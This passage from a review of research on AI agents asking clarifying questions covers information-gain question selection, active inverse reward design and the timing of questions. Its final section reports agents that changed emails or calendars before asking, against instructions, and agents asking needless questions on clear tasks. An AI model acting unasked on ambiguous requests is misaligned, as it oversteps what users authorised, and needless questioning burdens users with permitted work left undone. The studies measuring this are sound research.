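A robot can also choose what type of feedback to request, such as a demonstration or a comparison. Jeon and colleagues propose requesting the type with the highest expected information gain, using their model of how people choose. People can make mistakes in this model, so the robot has to leave out any unpredictability that has nothing to do with the objective:

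gain = H(response) − average of H(response | objective)

If someone doesn't care which of two routes a robot takes, their choice is unpredictable. But it is equally unpredictable under every objective, so the information gain from asking is zero.

The best type of question changes as the robot learns. The earlier lava example had three candidates. The goal was worth 2 under A and B, and the lava penalty was 4 under A and 1 under B. Under C, the goal was worth nothing and the lava penalty was 2. The robot can ask whether it should stop or carry on, or it can show the person the lava route and the detour and ask which is better.

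| What the robot has heard so far | Gain from "stop or carry on?" | Gain from comparing the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 bits | 0.17 bits |
| "Stop" once | 0.15 bits | 0.14 bits |
| "Stop" twice | 0.06 bits | 0.12 bits |

At first, asking whether to stop is better because it separates B from the other two. Once B is unlikely, the robot mainly needs to tell A from C, and only the comparison can do that.

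Jeon and colleagues tested active selection on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in the cells, and the learner had to find the three weights. At each of ten steps, it could request a demonstration of a route between a start and a goal, chosen from ten such pairs in each grid, or a comparison between two routes. Simulated people responded without error, and the learner discarded every set of weights that contradicted their responses. The researchers repeated this for 50 true rewards.

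The learner got most from demonstrations early on and from comparisons later. Demonstrations alone narrowed the candidates quickly but then stopped helping, while comparisons alone took longer but eventually narrowed them further. A learner that could request either ended with lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer steps than one that used only comparisons. Two earlier systems had also used demonstrations before comparisons, but their designers had set that order by hand.

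One reason to ask for a demonstration before comparisons is that a demonstration selects one route from many and can therefore provide several bits, while a comparison provides at most one. If 64 equally likely objectives fall into eight equal groups, each with its own best route, a demonstration provides 3 bits. The eight remaining objectives share the same best route, so demonstrating it again adds nothing, but a comparison between two worse routes might still separate them.

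The learner in the experiment counted how many candidates each request would leave instead of using the information-gain formula. It scored demonstrations by the average count but comparisons by the count after the less helpful answer, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage and may have made demonstrations look somewhat better. It also treated every request as equally laborious. If a demonstration takes ten minutes and gives 3 bits, while a comparison takes twenty seconds and gives 1 bit, the demonstration gives less information per minute of the person's time. Jeon and colleagues note that such differences in effort would be easy to add.

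### Asking a designer to choose between reward functions

Inverse reward design learns from the one reward function a designer settles on. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the designer a series of small choices between reward functions, and selects which choices to offer by their expected information gain.

In their example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best ticket on her training list, a $7 nonstop day flight, and never notices that she left out night flights. Inverse reward design can infer from her function that the $7 flight is best, but not whether she minds flying at night. The active version therefore offers her two functions that ignore stops. One leads the program to a $6 night flight and the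 other to an $8 day flight. Both are worse than the $7 ticket, but Alice chooses the one that leads to the $8 flight, and the program learns that she minds flying at night.

Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than a single best choice. If a designer who never makes mistakes picks the best of ten reward functions, there are ten possible results, or 3.3 bits of information. Pairwise choices can rank all ten, and there are about 3.6 million possible rankings, or 21.8 bits. Short lists also make it easier to compute the normalising constant that made inverse reward design hard to compute, because the program has to sum only over the functions on the list and can plan for a pool of them in advance.

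Mindermann and colleagues designed two kinds of question. In a discrete query, the designer picks from a short list of complete reward functions. The program builds the list by repeatedly adding the function that most raises the expected information gain. In a feature query, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with sliders.

They tested both with a simulated designer on two problems. The first was to choose among 100 flights, each with 20 features. The second was to move a robot around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects, where it should stay near the hot ones and away from the cold ones. After each of 20 questions, they measured regret on new flights or grids.

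Even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better on the first question because they identified the best behaviour sooner. Active selection then clearly outperformed random selection. Building the list one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists. Feature queries were effective even when the designer set only one weight at a time.

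The designer could also answer questions about simple reward functions while the program inferred a more complicated one. In one test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the questions contained only weighted sums. The program still inferred the reward well if its candidates included interactions. If it wrongly assumed a weighted sum, it became confident but had high regret.

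All the answers came from the same formula that the program used to interpret them, with the correct β, so the results don't show how well real designers would answer. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that people answer long lists as accurately as short ones, an assumption they call unrealistic. And no question can reveal the value of something the training environment lacks, such as the lava missing from Alice's earlier map. He and Dragan's method of choosing new environments could help if someone has included lava in the candidate environments.

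### What the robot loses by choosing the question

When the robot chooses the type of feedback, the type is no longer evidence of what the person values. In the earlier example, a push onto the dry detour raised the robot's belief that the person valued the goal from 0.50 to 0.72, because they could have switched the robot off instead. A push the robot had requested would leave the belief at 0.50.

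The robot can recover most of this evidence by offering the alternative. Suppose it asks whether to take the dry detour or stop. A person who values the goal highly chooses the detour 88% of the time, and one who doesn't chooses it 38% of the time, so hearing "the detour" raises the robot's belief that the person values the goal highly to 0.70. The robot also knows which options the person saw, so it avoids the mistakes that come from guessing them.

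A robot can only ask about alternatives it has thought of. If it offers only two routes to a goal, someone who wants it to stay where it is can only say which route is less bad, and the robot will be wrong if it infers that they want it to reach the goal. People therefore need a way to reject the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests agents with a language model that simulates a user who knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The model answers the agent's clarifying question in one sentence, or says it is irrelevant if the background doesn't contain an answer. In a version where the user decides when to stop, the model also judges whether the agent's final answer matches the intended meaning.

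### Language models that select their own questions

To calculate information gain, a language model needs a list of candidate solutions, so Kobalczyk and colleagues have it generate a sample of them, along with a handful of questions. For each solution, the model works out how someone who wanted that solution would answer each question. It then asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly, adds the reply to the task description and starts again.

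They tried this on a guessing game in which the model had to identify an animal with ten yes-or-no questions. Each round, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five questions. If nine of the 20 live in water and one is a penguin, asking whether the animal lives in water gains 0.99 bits, while asking whether it is a penguin gains only 0.29. The model found the right animal sooner when it asked the question with the largest gain than when it wrote a single question or picked the best of its five itself.

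The method worked better when it treated all the listed animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities, because the animals the model rated most likely weren't the ones the other player tended to have in mind. The method also needed a varied list. Prompting for "diverse, and representative" animals improved coverage considerably for a ten-animal list but only slightly for a 30-animal list.

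In a second experiment, the model had to write a program, and it asked either whether a proposed test case was correct or what the program should output for some input. After four questions, choosing questions by information gain again led to more correct programs, and questions about the output were often more informative. However, the replies came from a correct program, so they were never wrong or vague. They also gave the model worked examples, which can help it write a correct program even when the request was clear.

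The advantage of calculating information gain was smaller for the more capable models. The study's models included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may need less help choosing a question. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that models without an explicit measure of uncertainty favour generic, safe questions. Its agent asks for missing details when a call to a software tool fails, but only if an answer should both reduce uncertainty about the goal and improve its tool use.

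### Deciding whether to ask

An agent can be unsure for reasons that asking the user would not resolve. For example, it may know which shirt the user wants but have trouble finding it among similar ones. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the model give two numbers before each action, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request seems, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent must ask the user if the second number reaches 0.5.

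Matsnev tested five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half the requests. A shopping request might omit the colour, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". He scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests they asked about. Averaged over the models, the method raised F1 on the household tasks by 73% compared with asking for a single confidence score, and by 36% compared with a version that also kept its earlier scores.

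These gains look less impressive next to an agent that always asks, which would have an F1 of 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete. The method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. It did tell incomplete requests from complete ones in about 68% of household cases, but in only about 49% of shopping cases, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. This may not always be a fault, because people sometimes ask for a shirt under a certain price and don't mind the colour.

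The extra self-assessment also slightly lowered task success. Across all the tests, including some without removed details, the average was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the method. Matsnev found that in some failed runs the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete. The threshold also doesn't vary with the stakes, so the agent asks as readily about the colour of a shirt as about something it can't undo.

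### When the answer comes too late

If an agent builds a quarterly report for calendar quarters and then learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, it has to redo much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* to argue that the user's answer loses value as the agent commits to an interpretation. They reason that if half the agent's actions so far depend on the missing detail, learning it now is worth at most half as much as learning it at the start.

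They tested this on 84 incomplete requests from LHAW by supplying the missing information at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that use software tools (MCP-Atlas) and for code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). An input is something like the location of a file.

| When the information arrives | Tools, goal missing | Tools, input missing | Code, goal missing | Code, input missing |
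|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the goal within its first few actions but can wait until about halfway to ask about an input. The figures support asking early better than they support asking about goals sooner than inputs. Halfway through the tool tasks, learning the goal added 0.04 and learning an input added 0.03.

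They also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That holds for inputs on the tool tasks, but late information still helped a lot on the code repairs. The samples are small. On the code repairs, agents did better when they got the missing goal or input 10% of the way through than when they had it from the start, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

In a separate study, three models could ask questions during 100 sessions each of simulated office work. Every request lacked something.

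| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Every request was incomplete, so GPT-5.2's asking rate of 52% isn't enough to call it an over-asker, as Gulati and colleagues do, even if agents could do some of the tasks without the missing detail. The models that asked tended to ask late. It's unclear how much this harmed them, because the office tasks were so hard that supplying the goal had no reliable effect at any point. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions than Claude but succeeded less often, so the low success rates probably have more to do with the tasks than with the questions.

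### Acting before asking

Asking late is worse when the agent has already sent an email or changed someone's calendar. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. In one, the user wants to forward an email called "Q3 Plan", but the inbox contains two with that subject from the same sender. Every agent had instructions to ask a short question instead of guessing when a request was ambiguous.

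In 192 of the 495 ambiguous runs (38.8%), the agent changed something before asking. It asked an appropriate question without changing anything in 281 runs, and did neither in the other 22. The rate of acting first ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 76% when the item belonged to a thread or a recurring series and 11% when it stood alone, so agents seem to miss an ambiguity more easily when the candidates are connected. Some of these tasks may not have needed a question. Human judges reached a majority on 13 of the ambiguous tasks, and on ten of those the majority said the agent should ask.

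On the 156 clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the model that acted before asking least often. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous. At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash would act before asking on 40 of them and ask 23 needless questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would act before asking on 20 and ask 156 needless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better choice if acting on an unclear request does, on average, at least 6.6 times as much harm as a needless question. That seems likely for emails to customers but doubtful for unsent drafts.

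Developers can shift this balance with an instruction. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing an item the user hadn't named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Telling the models to list their intended changes first lowered completion by only 2 to 7 points, but the drop in unauthorised changes was statistically significant for just one of the three. The drop in completion from asking is probably overstated, because nobody answered the agents' questions and many of the unfinished tasks needed only a "yes" from the user.
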